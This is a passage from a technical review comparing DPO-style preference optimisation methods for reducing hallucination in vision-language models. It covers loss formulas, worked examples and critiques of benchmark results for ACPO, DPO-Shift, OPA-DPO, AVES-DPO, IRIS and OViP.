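Here $\alpha$ is a fixed weight, so this term's pull doesn't weaken as the chosen reward grows, unlike the anchor's. The total weight on $g_w$ is $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)) + \alpha$. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the DPO part contributes 0.05 at the start of training and the supervised part contributes 1. The supervised part's share then grows, because the DPO part shrinks as the reward gap widens. Cho and colleagues conclude that a large $\alpha$ can pull the model far from its reference. The usable range in their plots is narrow, since weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, a weight of 1 worked well, and a weight of 10 produced extreme deviation.

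If a person or a stronger model wrote the chosen answers, a dominant log-likelihood term can also increase hallucination by bringing back the guessing that Sun and colleagues attribute to supervised tuning. The risk should be smaller if the chosen answers are close to what the model can recognise in the image and generate itself.

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding a supervised term to the loss prevented the fall in refusals. At least in that case, selecting better pairs helped more, as training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusals further.

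DPO-Positive applies a penalty only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big).$$

If the chosen reward is +0.2, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO. If it is −0.3 and $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 1.5, and the loss in the example rises from 0.40 to 1.17. The original work used values of $\lambda$ from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). Cho and colleagues object that even this penalty does not rule out displacement. For any fixed fall in the chosen answer's likelihood, the penalty is finite, but the gap between the chosen and rejected answers can grow without limit. Driving the rejected answer's likelihood to zero therefore still brings the loss to zero. How much this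 matters depends on how long training continues.

### Weaker penalties on the rejected answer

Another group of remedies adds nothing for the chosen answer and reduces the pressure on the rejected one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With the gradients used above and $f = 0.7$, the chosen answer changes by $4 - 0.7 \times 5 = +0.5$, compared with −1 under DPO. The rejected answer changes by −1.3, so the gap widens by only 1.8. Yang and colleagues derive this trade-off, in which a smaller $f$ makes the chosen answer more likely but widens the gap less. They recommend values of $f$ close to 1. The method helps only if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, which they found in 71.4% of the test pairs from UltraFeedback, a text-only dataset.

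This loss is closer to an anchor than it looks. Rearranging the expression inside the sigmoid gives

$$\hat r(x,y_w) - f\,\hat r(x,y_l) = f\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big) + (1-f)\,\hat r(x,y_w).$$

Weakening the penalty on the rejected answer is the same as slightly shrinking the DPO gap and adding a bonus for the chosen answer's reward, with a weight of 0.05 when $f = 0.95$. The bonus also applies to the opening words that the two answers share, whose rewards cancel under ordinary DPO.

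Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. In the loss, the method replaces the tuned model's probability of that answer with a mixture of the tuned and reference models' probabilities, $\lambda\pi_\theta + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so suppressing the rejected answer can widen the log gap by at most 0.69. They prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability if every step lowers the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes how DPO's derivation measures distance from the reference model.

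IPO (identity preference optimization) sets a target for the gap, so that widening it further no longer lowers the loss. In terms of implicit rewards, its loss is

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

IPO's loss is lowest when the reward gap is 0.5, whatever the value of $\beta$. The gap reached about 27 in Huang and colleagues' DPO run, so it is unsurprising that IPO barely moved the rewards. Limiting the gap leaves less room for displacement but does not prevent it, because both answers can become less likely as the gap approaches its target. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement under IPO.

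SimPO (simple preference optimization) removes the reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the gap the model should exceed. Dividing by $|y|$ prevents long answers from gaining or losing simply because they contain more tokens. The loss does not tie the chosen answer to its earlier probability, so SimPO addresses length bias more than displacement.

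A weaker penalty can also apply to selected pairs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) say in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* that obviously wrong rejected answers keep producing large, unhelpful gradients after their loss has become negligible. Their method starts with supervised training that includes mild rejected answers at low weight, then moves to the preference stage.

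*DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the whole gap by a number between 1 and 2 that is larger for easy pairs, to keep the model from drifting too far on them. It estimates how easy a pair is in two ways. The first compares how well each answer matches the image according to CLIP. The second uses the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under an untuned vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B by default. When that is also the model being tuned, the second method is generic by the definition used here, because it neither changes nor compares inputs.

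The two versions make a useful comparison. On AMBER, untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 36.4% of its descriptions and mentioned 51.0% of the objects present.

| Training | Descriptions with a hallucination | Object coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| Weighted by CLIP match | 31.9% | 58.0% |
| Weighted by log-probability | 29.9% | 57.6% |
| Weighted by both | 28.0% | 57.4% |

The full method improved on DPO by 7.7 points, and the log-probability weighting alone achieved 5.8 of them while lowering coverage by less than a point. This is some of the better evidence for a generic change to the loss. But the DPO figures come from weights released with BPO, not from a run that Qiu and colleagues trained alongside their own. Their multiplier also raises the effective $\beta$ on every pair, so a DPO run with a higher constant $\beta$ would help to show whether weighting pairs differently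 matters. The training pairs also came from BPO, and some of the rejected answers in them come from weakened images.

### How ACPO sets the penalty

Asymmetric constrained preference optimization (ACPO), the method that Huang and colleagues propose, makes DPO-Shift's factor vary during training. It first sets a target for the gap, in proportion to the combined length of the two answers:

$$\tau = \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|), \qquad \delta = 0.1.$$

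(This $\delta$ is a reward per token, not the anchor's threshold.) An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so a fixed target would be easy for long answers and hard for short ones. The method then finds the factor $\alpha^*$ that would make the weighted gap equal to the target, $\hat r(x,y_w) - \alpha^*\,\hat r(x,y_l) = \tau$:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\hat r(x,y_w) - \tau}{\hat r(x,y_l)}.$$

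After limiting this to a range, which gives $\hat\alpha$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat\alpha\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The formal range is 0 to 1, but the experiments used 0.3 to 0.95, so the penalty on the rejected answer never disappeared.

A stop-gradient makes the optimiser treat $\hat\alpha$ as a constant when it calculates the update. Without this, the method would not work. Whenever $\alpha^*$ lies inside the range, the expression in the sigmoid equals $\tau$ by construction. The loss would then be the same for any small change in the model, and the gradient would be zero. With $\hat\alpha$ held constant, the gradient is

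$$-\,\sigma(-u)\,\big(\nabla\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat\alpha\,\nabla\hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad u = \hat r(x,y_w) - \hat\alpha\,\hat r(x,y_l).$$

Suppose the chosen answer has 12 tokens and the rejected answer has 8, so that $\tau = 2$. If the rewards early in training are 0.4 and −0.8, the gap is 1.2, which is below the target. The formula gives $\alpha^* = (0.4 - 2)/(-0.8) = 2$, and the upper limit reduces it to 0.95, which is nearly ordinary DPO. If the rewards later reach 0.5 and −3, the gap of 3.5 exceeds the target, and $\alpha^* = (0.5 - 2)/(-3) = 0.5$. The rejected answer then receives half as much weight as the chosen one.

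Huang and colleagues describe this as relaxing the pressure on the rejected answer, which is correct relative to the chosen answer but not relative to DPO at the same rewards. In the second case, DPO has almost stopped learning from the pair, with a weight of $\sigma(-3.5) \approx 0.03$ on each answer. ACPO's weight is $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ on the chosen answer and half that, 0.06, on the rejected one. Both weights are larger than DPO's, and the chosen answer's weight increases more. ACPO may work less by reducing the pressure on rejected answers than by continuing to raise the likelihood of chosen ones on pairs where DPO's weights are close to zero.

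The target is also stricter than Huang and colleagues suggest. They interpret $\delta = 0.1$ as making each correct token about 1.1 times as likely. But the implicit reward includes the factor $\beta = 0.1$, so a reward of 0.1 per token requires a log ratio of 1, which means the token must become about 2.7 times as likely. A token that starts with a probability above 0.37 cannot gain that much.

ACPO should therefore differ most from DPO-Shift on short answers. ACPO's average gap at the end of training was about 30, which is the target for a pair with 300 tokens in total. For much longer pairs, the gap may never reach the target, in which case $\hat\alpha$ stays at 0.95 and the loss is the same as DPO-Shift's with $f = 0.95$.

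The formula can also reduce the relative penalty to its minimum even when the rejected answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model. The rejected reward is then positive, so $\alpha^*$ is negative whenever the chosen reward is below the target, and the lower limit sets $\hat\alpha$ to 0.3. Huang and colleagues set this case aside because the rejected reward is negative for most of training.

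### ACPO's results

Huang and colleagues trained the 14-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3-Instruct for one epoch, using the same pairs for every method. They froze the image encoder and the connecting layer and tuned only the language model. The table gives the POPE scores, where higher is better. β-DPO, the one method not yet described, adjusts $\beta$ for each batch.

| Method | 14B | 8B |
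|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

The 14B column looks encouraging for generic terms, since every alternative did better than DPO and three did better than the untuned model. In the 8B column, however, only ACPO improved on the untuned model, and IPO, SimPO and β-DPO did worse than DPO. DPO-Shift gained 2.11 points over DPO at 14B but only 0.02 at 8B. A generic term that helps one model may therefore not help a smaller one from the same family, even with the same training data.

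Some of the poor results may come from the settings. Huang and colleagues say they searched for good settings for every baseline, but also say SimPO and β-DPO kept the configurations from their original papers. They describe DPO-Shift as adding a fixed offset to the DPO loss, whereas Yang and colleagues' formula multiplies the rejected reward. If Huang and colleagues used 0.95 as an offset, the DPO-Shift row reports results for a different method.

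ACPO's advantage also depends heavily on the baseline. It scores 2.33 points above DPO at 14B but only 0.74 above the untuned model, and 2.47 and 0.52 points above them at 8B. Most of its lead over DPO exists because DPO lowered the untuned model's score. If the evaluation used the 9,000 questions of one POPE image collection, a score near 89 has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the gains over the untuned model are small and the 0.22-point lead over DPO-Shift at 14B is negligible. Huang and colleagues report a significance test (p < 0.01) only for the improvement over DPO. The test resamples the benchmark questions, so it does not measure how much the score would vary between training runs.

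In the ablation, ACPO with the factor fixed at 1 becomes DPO and scores 86.89 on POPE. With the varying factor but a fixed target instead of one based on length, it scores 88.51, so the unequal weighting of the two answers accounts for about 70% of the gain on POPE. The length-based target matters more on MMBench, a test of general ability, where removing it lowers the score from 0.830 to 0.808.

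At 14B, ACPO also had the best scores of the methods compared on two other hallucination benchmarks, HallusionBench (70.0) and AMBER (90.79). However, the paper gives only a single AMBER score, without separate figures for hallucinated descriptions or object coverage. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the tuned model invents fewer objects in its descriptions or, if it does, whether that is because it mentions less. The paper also groups MM-IFEval with the hallucination tests, but the large gain there, from 0.480 to 0.570, is in following instructions.

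ACPO also beat every baseline when Huang and colleagues used Gemini to judge pairs of answers, with the chosen answers from held-out preference data as the standard. ACPO is designed to make chosen answers more likely, so this comparison partly measures whether the training worked as intended. That makes it weaker evidence of accuracy than a check against the image.

The study's main limitation for choosing between generic and image-contrastive terms is that it compares generic losses only with one another, with no baseline that contains an image-contrastive term. It shows that changing how DPO weights the two answers can turn a drop in POPE performance into a small gain on the same data, but it cannot show whether a term that compares images would have gained more.

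The data make even that result hard to generalise. The roughly 320,000 preference pairs are private, so other researchers cannot add the missing baseline to the same experiment. The pairs also contain some image contrast. For description tasks, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answer with the image in view. The model before preference tuning produced the rejected answer from the image directly, by continuing the opening of the chosen answer with the image, or by continuing that opening without the image. A continuation written without the image comes almost entirely from the model's language prior, and training against it teaches the model to prefer what the image adds. Huang and colleagues do not report how many such pairs there are or what happens without them, so part of ACPO's success may come from withholding images when building the data.

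## Building preference pairs from the model's own answers

The remedies above change the loss so that the chosen answer stays likely. The alternative is to start with chosen answers that already have fairly high probability under the model, and the obvious source is the model itself. If better pairs reduced hallucination enough on their own, an image-contrastive term would be unnecessary. But most methods that build such pairs also keep an image-contrastive term in the loss, so their ablations are more useful here than their overall results.

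### Why it matters who wrote the answers

DPO can do little with a chosen answer that the model would almost never give. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, derive this from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures distance from the reference model in the objective behind DPO:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

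If an answer has a probability near zero under the reference model and a noticeable probability under the tuned model, the ratio of the tuned probability to the reference probability is very large, and so is the penalty. They conclude that DPO can never learn such an answer. They call an answer on-policy if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold, and off-policy otherwise.

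Suppose a chosen answer of 100 tokens starts with a log-probability of −300 and training raises it to −250. With $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward is now +5. If the rejected answer's reward is still zero, DPO's weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so learning from this pair has nearly stopped, even though the model will still, in practice, never produce the chosen answer.

"Never" is too strong, because a language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is large rather than infinite. Long answers also have tiny probabilities, even when the model wrote them itself. At an average log-probability of −0.9 per token, a 100-token answer sampled from the model has a total of −90, so the average per token is a better guide than the total. And an answer can be useful without becoming likely as a whole. If a correction changes "blue sofa" to "red sofa", it helps by making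 "red" more likely at that point, whatever the rest of the description looks like.

Measurements support the milder claim. Yang, Luo and colleagues found that ordinary DPO barely changed the average per-token log-probability of 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) collected 200 hallucinated descriptions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared GPT-4V's corrections with the model's own. The model assigned GPT-4V's corrections a much lower probability than the original descriptions, and its own corrections about the same probability as the originals.

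Using an outside author for one of the answers also makes the two easy to tell apart. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model with human captions as the chosen answers and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. The reward model ranked only 36% of the pairs in a preference benchmark correctly, worse than guessing. When they used it to select among a model's captions, it picked more hallucinated ones in every test. It had apparently learned to recognise the author instead of the errors. Taking both answers from one model removes the authorship cue, although other cues, such as length, can remain.

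### From samples to pairs

In the basic procedure, the model answers each training question, usually several times. A checker then scores the answers, or a corrector rewrites the false parts. The better version becomes the chosen answer and the worse one the rejected answer, and DPO tunes the model on these pairs. Some methods then repeat the process with the tuned model, because its errors may have changed.

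Yang, Luo and colleagues point out a weakness of sampling without correction in RLAIF-V, an earlier method that pairs two of the model's answers. If both answers mention a fork that isn't in the image, preferring one to the other doesn't discourage the model from mentioning it. Correction can remove the fork, but the corrected text may be less like what the model would write itself.

Self-generated answers may still be checked by much stronger systems. AVES-DPO, proposed by Lim and colleagues, uses object detectors and two larger vision-language models to identify what is false. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on the tuned model's own probabilities. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer from better and worse versions of the image, on the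 assumption that the better version gives the better answer.

An altered image can therefore enter when the model writes the answers, in the loss, or in both.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Altered image used to write answers | Altered image used in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | GPT-4V's correction, and a reference answer | Model's answer | No | Yes |
| AVES-DPO | Model's own correction | Model's first answer | No | No |
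| IRIS | Sample with the highest score | Sample with the lowest score | No | Yes |
| OViP | Good sample | Poor sample | No | Yes |
| Blind preference optimization | Human-preferred answer | Human-rejected answer, and model's answer without the image | Yes | No |
| P2-DPO | Model's answer with visual help | Model's answer to a degraded image | Yes | Yes |

Only AVES-DPO leaves the image intact throughout.

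### OPA-DPO: supervised training on the corrections first

OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), from Yang, Luo and colleagues, keeps GPT-4V as the corrector but trains the model on the corrections before DPO begins. GPT-4V checks each sentence of the model's answer and makes the smallest revision that fixes it. Supervised training then runs for two epochs on the revised answers and on reference answers from the RLAIF-V dataset. DPO uses the trained model as both its starting point and its reference model, so the corrections no longer have a low probability under either.

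The DPO stage adds an anchor and an image-contrastive term, which uses a copy of the image with 30% of its pixels masked. The whole procedure uses 4,800 examples. The table gives the ablations for LLaVA-1.5-7B. "Stuck" is the share of AMBER descriptions that repeat a phrase or sentence without ending.

| Training | AMBER: with a hallucination | AMBER: object coverage | AMBER: stuck | Object HalBench: with an invented object |
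|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | – | 55.7% |
| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | – | 28.0% |
| Full loss without the supervised step | 22.6% | 48.0% | – | 23.0% |
| Supervised step, then DPO | 16.2% | 50.4% | 15.1% | 13.0% |
| Supervised step, then DPO and anchor | 15.4% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 14.7% |
| Supervised step, then DPO and image term | 13.2% | 45.6% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| Everything | 11.6% | 47.9% | 0.6% | 13.0% |

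On AMBER, the full procedure lowers the hallucination rate by 23.1 points. The supervised step accounts for 11.5 points, DPO on the answer pairs for 7.0, and the image term and anchor together for the remaining 4.6. About 80% of the reduction therefore remains without the image term or the anchor. On Object HalBench, the answer-level rate is the same with or without them. The version without them also covers more objects.

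But about one in seven of its AMBER descriptions gets stuck repeating itself, which makes that version hard to recommend. The anchor alone doesn't solve this, and the image term solves only part of it. Fixing repetition doesn't obviously require comparing images, so a generic fix, such as extra training on ending an answer, might work too. On Object HalBench, the share of object mentions that were invented was also higher without both terms, at 9.6% compared with 4.3%.

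The ablation gives weaker support to the theory about on-policy data. If DPO could learn almost nothing from off-policy corrections, the DPO stage should achieve much less without the supervised step. On AMBER, it lowered the 7B model's rate by 12.1 points without that step and by 11.6 points after it. As a share of the starting rate, the reductions were 35% without the step and 50% after it, which fits the theory better. The 13B model's results also fit better, with reductions of 4.3 points without the supervised step and 8.6 points after it.

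The supervised step may help mostly because it is useful training by itself, rather than because it makes the chosen answers on-policy. It moved the 7B model much further from the untuned model than DPO alone did, with an average KL divergence per token of 0.276 compared with 0.039. A useful control would apply supervised fine-tuning on equally accurate answers about other images, then run DPO on the original pairs. If the results were as good, the gain would not be due to making the chosen answers on-policy.

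### AVES-DPO: self-correction with an ordinary loss

AVES-DPO is the cleanest test of a generic procedure because its loss is plain DPO. The method splits a description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors check whether each object is present, and two Qwen3-VL models with roughly 30 billion parameters each decide cases where the detectors disagree and check the attributes and relations. The tuned model then rewrites its own answer to remove errors and add missing detail. The new text goes through the same checks, up to three times for the 7B model, and the method discards answers that still fail.

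Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,200 such pairs cut the share of its Object HalBench answers with an invented object from 51.4% to 12.2%. Lim and colleagues also trained it on 5,200 pairs with GPT-4V's corrections, and the share fell only to 38.4%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 32.5% to 12.6% with self-corrections and to 31.7% with GPT-4V's. An ordinary loss can evidently reduce hallucination substantially when the pairs suit the model.

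However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers. The self-corrected answers passed repeated checks by detectors and larger models, but Lim and colleagues describe no such filter for GPT-4V's corrections. Putting both sets through the same filter would separate this effect from that of accuracy.

Object coverage on AMBER also fell sharply, from 50.5% to 40.8%. In a separate test of the checking system, LLaVA-1.5-7B corrected its answers on Object HalBench without any preference tuning, and 40.2% of the corrected answers still contained an invented object, compared with 12.2% for the tuned model. The training answers went through more filtering, but the tuned model probably also learned to avoid mentioning objects in general.

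The larger model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, shows more side effects. Its hallucination rate on MMHalBench rose from 54% to 58%, and its score on MME, a test of general perception and knowledge, fell from 1,528 to 1,364. The part of MME that tests reading text in images accounted for 60 of the lost points.

### IRIS: the model scores its own answers

IRIS replaces the outside checker with the implicit reward. The model gives five answers to each question, and the method measures how much more likely each answer has become since the previous version of the model. It does this once with the image, for $r_{\text{image}}$, and once without it, for $r_{\text{text}}$, both averaged per token. The score is

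$$S = r_{\text{image}} - 0.7\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}).$$

The penalty applies when an answer has gained more without the image than with it, which Li, Yan and colleagues interpret as a sign of a language prior. For example, an answer with $r_{\text{image}} = 0.10$ and $r_{\text{text}} = 0.02$ scores 0.10. An answer with 0.12 and 0.20 scores $0.12 - 0.7 \times 0.08 = 0.064$, so the first answer ranks higher even though the second has the higher $r_{\text{image}}$. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. The model generates its answers from the intact image, but the method still has to compare each answer's gains with and without the image to select the pairs.

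The method still uses human feedback. Before the first round, the model gets supervised training on 5,700 human-corrected examples from RLHF-V. The first round's score then measures how much this training raised each answer's likelihood, so it reflects some of what the model learned from the human corrections. A filter also replaces the chosen answer with the human-corrected one when the lengths look suspicious or the pair conflicts with the human reference.

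Two rounds of IRIS lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER to 11.3% while keeping coverage at 51.1%, slightly above the untuned model's.

| Loss on self-generated pairs | AMBER: with a hallucination | Object HalBench: with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised training) | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 30.7% | 18.0% |
| DPO and anchor | 25.4% | 19.3% |
| DPO and image term | 10.4% | 10.2% |
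| All three | 11.3% | 8.7% |

On AMBER, self-generated pairs with plain DPO made the model worse than it was after supervised training, and adding the anchor only restored its earlier performance. The image-contrastive term reduced the hallucination rate by 20 points. The pairs helped more on Object HalBench, but the image term again produced the largest drop. This is the strongest evidence among these methods that self-generated pairs are not a substitute for comparing images.

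The choice of pairs still matters once the image term is in place. After two rounds with the warm-up, static human pairs from RLHF-V gave an AMBER rate of 19.0%, compared with 11.3% for self-generated pairs. On Object HalBench, the rates were 17.3% and 8.6%. The method also takes little compute, since creating the pairs for one round takes an hour and a half on eight GPUs.

Repeating the procedure eventually lowers general performance. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of general questions about images, the 7B model scored 55.7 before tuning, rose to 56.4 after the second round and fell to 53.2 after the third. Leaving out the anchor lowered the second-round score to 52.3, so the anchor helps general ability somewhat, even though it slightly increased hallucination on AMBER when the image term was present.

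### OViP: making pairs during training

The methods so far keep their pairs fixed for at least a full round of training. OViP instead creates pairs from the current model at each step. The model gives 16 answers to a question, and an outside language model scores them against a reference answer. OViP keeps pairs of a good and a bad answer whose scores are far apart. If every answer is poor, it uses the reference answer as the chosen one. A language model then describes a scene that would fit the rejected answer, and an image generator produces an image of that scene. This serves as the altered image in an image-contrastive term.

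Liu, Wang and colleagues found that making pairs during training worked better than sampling them all beforehand, both with plain DPO and with their full loss. The advantage was at least 4 points on an index that combines five benchmarks to measure improvement over the untuned model. Object coverage also stayed above 50% with plain DPO when the pairs were made during training.

Their test of the loss terms is less encouraging for generic training. Starting from the untuned model, the full loss scored 4.32 on the index, compared with 4.23 without the answer-pair term and −2.29 without the image term, which is worse than no tuning. Starting from a model that already had DPO training, the three scores were 7.94, 7.71 and 4.56. The image term contributes more than the answer pairs in both settings. The negative score is hard to reconcile with the good results for online DPO, but Liu, Wang and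 colleagues also report that online DPO gets worse before it improves, so the length of the run may explain the negative score.

They also found that adding an anchor consistently increased hallucination and reduced general ability. In OPA-DPO, however, the anchor helped prevent endless repetition, and in IRIS it protected general ability. Whether an anchor helps evidently depends on the preference pairs and the other loss terms, so results from one recipe don't reliably predict results from another.

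OViP's most useful contribution to the comparison may be its emphasis on coverage. Liu, Wang and colleagues compute an F1 score from coverage and the share of mentions that are correct. On AMBER, OPA-DPO had a low hallucination rate but an F1 of 61.8, below the 65.0 of untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, F1 penalises caution heavily. When coverage is near 50% and about 95% of mentions are correct, losing a point of coverage lowers F1 more than three times as much as losing a point of correctness.

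Counting objects makes the trade-off easier to judge. If a model covers 50 of 100 objects in a set of images and 5% of its mentions are invented, it has mentioned about 2.6 objects that aren't there. The table applies this calculation to each study's AMBER averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The counts are estimates, because averages over images may not match the pooled totals.

| Training | Real objects mentioned, per 100 present | Invented objects mentioned |
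|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO | 51.6 → 47.9 | 4.3 → 1.1 |
| OPA-DPO without image term or anchor | 51.6 → 50.4 | 4.3 → 2.2 |
| AVES-DPO | 50.5 → 40.8 | 3.9 → 1.4 |
| IRIS | 50.1 → 51.1 | 4.8 → 1.3 |
| OViP, one epoch | 50.0 → 51.1 | 3.8 → 2.1 |

AVES-DPO leaves out nearly ten real objects to avoid two or three invented ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for some uses, but a method that avoids as many invented objects without losing coverage is better. OPA-DPO without its extra terms comes closer to that, apart from its problem with repetition.

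### Rejected answers from a missing or degraded image

In blind preference optimization, Li, Yang and colleagues use a missing image only to produce the extra rejected answer, $y_b$. The loss itself contains no altered image:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m,q,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y_w) - \hat r(m,q,y_b)\big).$$

Every reward is computed with the real image $m$, so both terms technically meet the definition of generic. Li, Yang and colleagues also suggest a text-only version that produces the extra answer by deleting words from the instruction. But building the data still requires removing images, so only the loss is generic.

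A model can satisfy the blind term without learning to use the image. If tuning learns only the purely textual shift $g(q,y)$ described earlier, the gap in the blind term is $\beta(g(q,y_w) - g(q,y_b))$, which can grow as large as needed. For example, if answers written without the image tend to be vague, the model can just learn to avoid vagueness. An image-contrastive term has the same answer on both sides, so $g(q,y_w)$ cancels and, apart from normalising terms, the textual shift does not widen the gap. Blind pairs take less compute, because training doesn't have to process a second version of the image, but they offer less assurance that the model has learned to use the image.

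The results concern safety rather than hallucination. On 275 test prompts, LLaVA-1.5 gave a safe response to 61.5% before tuning, 82.2% after DPO on the ordinary human-ranked pairs, and 89.1% with the blind pairs added. With the blind pairs alone, the rate was 61.1%, one fewer safe response than before tuning, so the blind pairs helped only when combined with the human-ranked ones.

The breakdown on MM-SafetyBench, a set of attacks on vision-language models, casts doubt on the intended explanation. The success rate of text-only attacks was 75.6% after DPO and 58.0% after blind preference optimization. Among the three kinds of attack that include an image, the rate after blind preference optimization was lower for one (42.5%, against 45.2% after DPO) and higher for the other two (63.9% against 60.7%, and 63.0% against 62.0%). If the blind pairs had mainly taught the model to look at the image,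 the improvement should have been larger for attacks that include one. A general increase in refusals would fit these numbers better.

P2-DPO is clearly not generic, since it uses the model's attention to find the most relevant part of the image. The model writes the chosen answer from the image with a crop of that part added, and the rejected answer from the image with that part mildly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts an answer to a noisy image with one from a decoding method that favours words that are more likely given the clean image than the noisy one.

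Only the first kind of pair has a DPO term under the original image. The second kind has its DPO term under the noisy image, to make the model robust to noise. A third term, the calibration loss, compares images directly:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_+,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_-,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m_+,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m_-,q)}\right),$$

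where $m_+$ is the image with the added crop and $m_-$ the erased image. The right-hand fraction involves only the frozen reference model, so it acts as a fixed target. The term makes the chosen answer more likely with the clearer view than with the erased one, which is an image-contrastive term in all but name.

Zhang, Li and colleagues used images and questions from RLHF-V but did not use its human preferences. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, P2-DPO lowered the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 26.7%, while DPO on the human pairs lowered it to 34.5%. P2-DPO's F1 on POPE was 87.4, compared with 86.4 for DPO on the human pairs and 85.1 before tuning. The benefit was smaller on newer models. The AMBER rate fell from 29.0% to 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and only from 39.1% to 38.2% for the 3-billion-parameter version. The paper gives no object coverage for any of these models.

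In the ablation, the AMBER rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B is 33.1% without the calibration loss and 29.3% with it. On these figures, the image comparison would account for about half of the gain over the untuned model, but the exact share is uncertain because the ablation's figure for the full method differs from the main result by 2.6 points. Removing the first kind of pair raised the rate to 34.7%, and removing the second raised it to 33.6%.

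### Whether the preference label matters

All these methods assume that the tuned model improves because the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this by running DPO on a Qwen3-VL model's own captions, with preferences assigned in three ways. A reward model picked the better caption in one run, an automatic verifier did so in another, and the third used random pairs.

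| Pairs | COCO captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 44.6% |
| Picked by the reward model | 39.0% |
| Picked by the verifier | 41.4% |
| Random | 41.2% |

Random pairs gained 3.4 points, doing as well as verified pairs, while the reward model's pairs gained the most, at 5.6 points. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that the label adds little and that the benefit of selecting pairs remains to be shown. This is hard to dispute for the verifier, whose pairs should have had an advantage because it checks captions with the same measure that the test uses. The reward model's 2.2-point lead over random pairs could be a real effect. But if the test used 500 captions, as the study's other COCO tests did, that lead is only 11 captions, and each rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

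It is odd that random pairs help, because the first DPO updates cancel on average when both answers come from the same model and chance decides which one is chosen. Part of the drop may be noise, and training could also have lowered the rate by making the captions shorter. Object coverage and average caption length for the random-pair run would help separate these explanations.

An ablation of IRIS suggests the same. Li, Yan and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the model's answers, with the rest of the method unchanged. After one round, the AMBER rates were 17.9% when the score ignored the image, 17.8% when it used only the probabilities with the image, and 17.5% with the full formula. A score that ignores the image is a poor guide to which answer describes it correctly, yet training on the pairs it selected worked almost as well. After the second round, the rates were 15.6%, 14.5%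 and 11.3%, so selection may matter more later. However, another table gives 12.8% for what should be the same setting as the 14.5% run, so the full formula's advantage over that setting is between 1.5 and 3.2 points.

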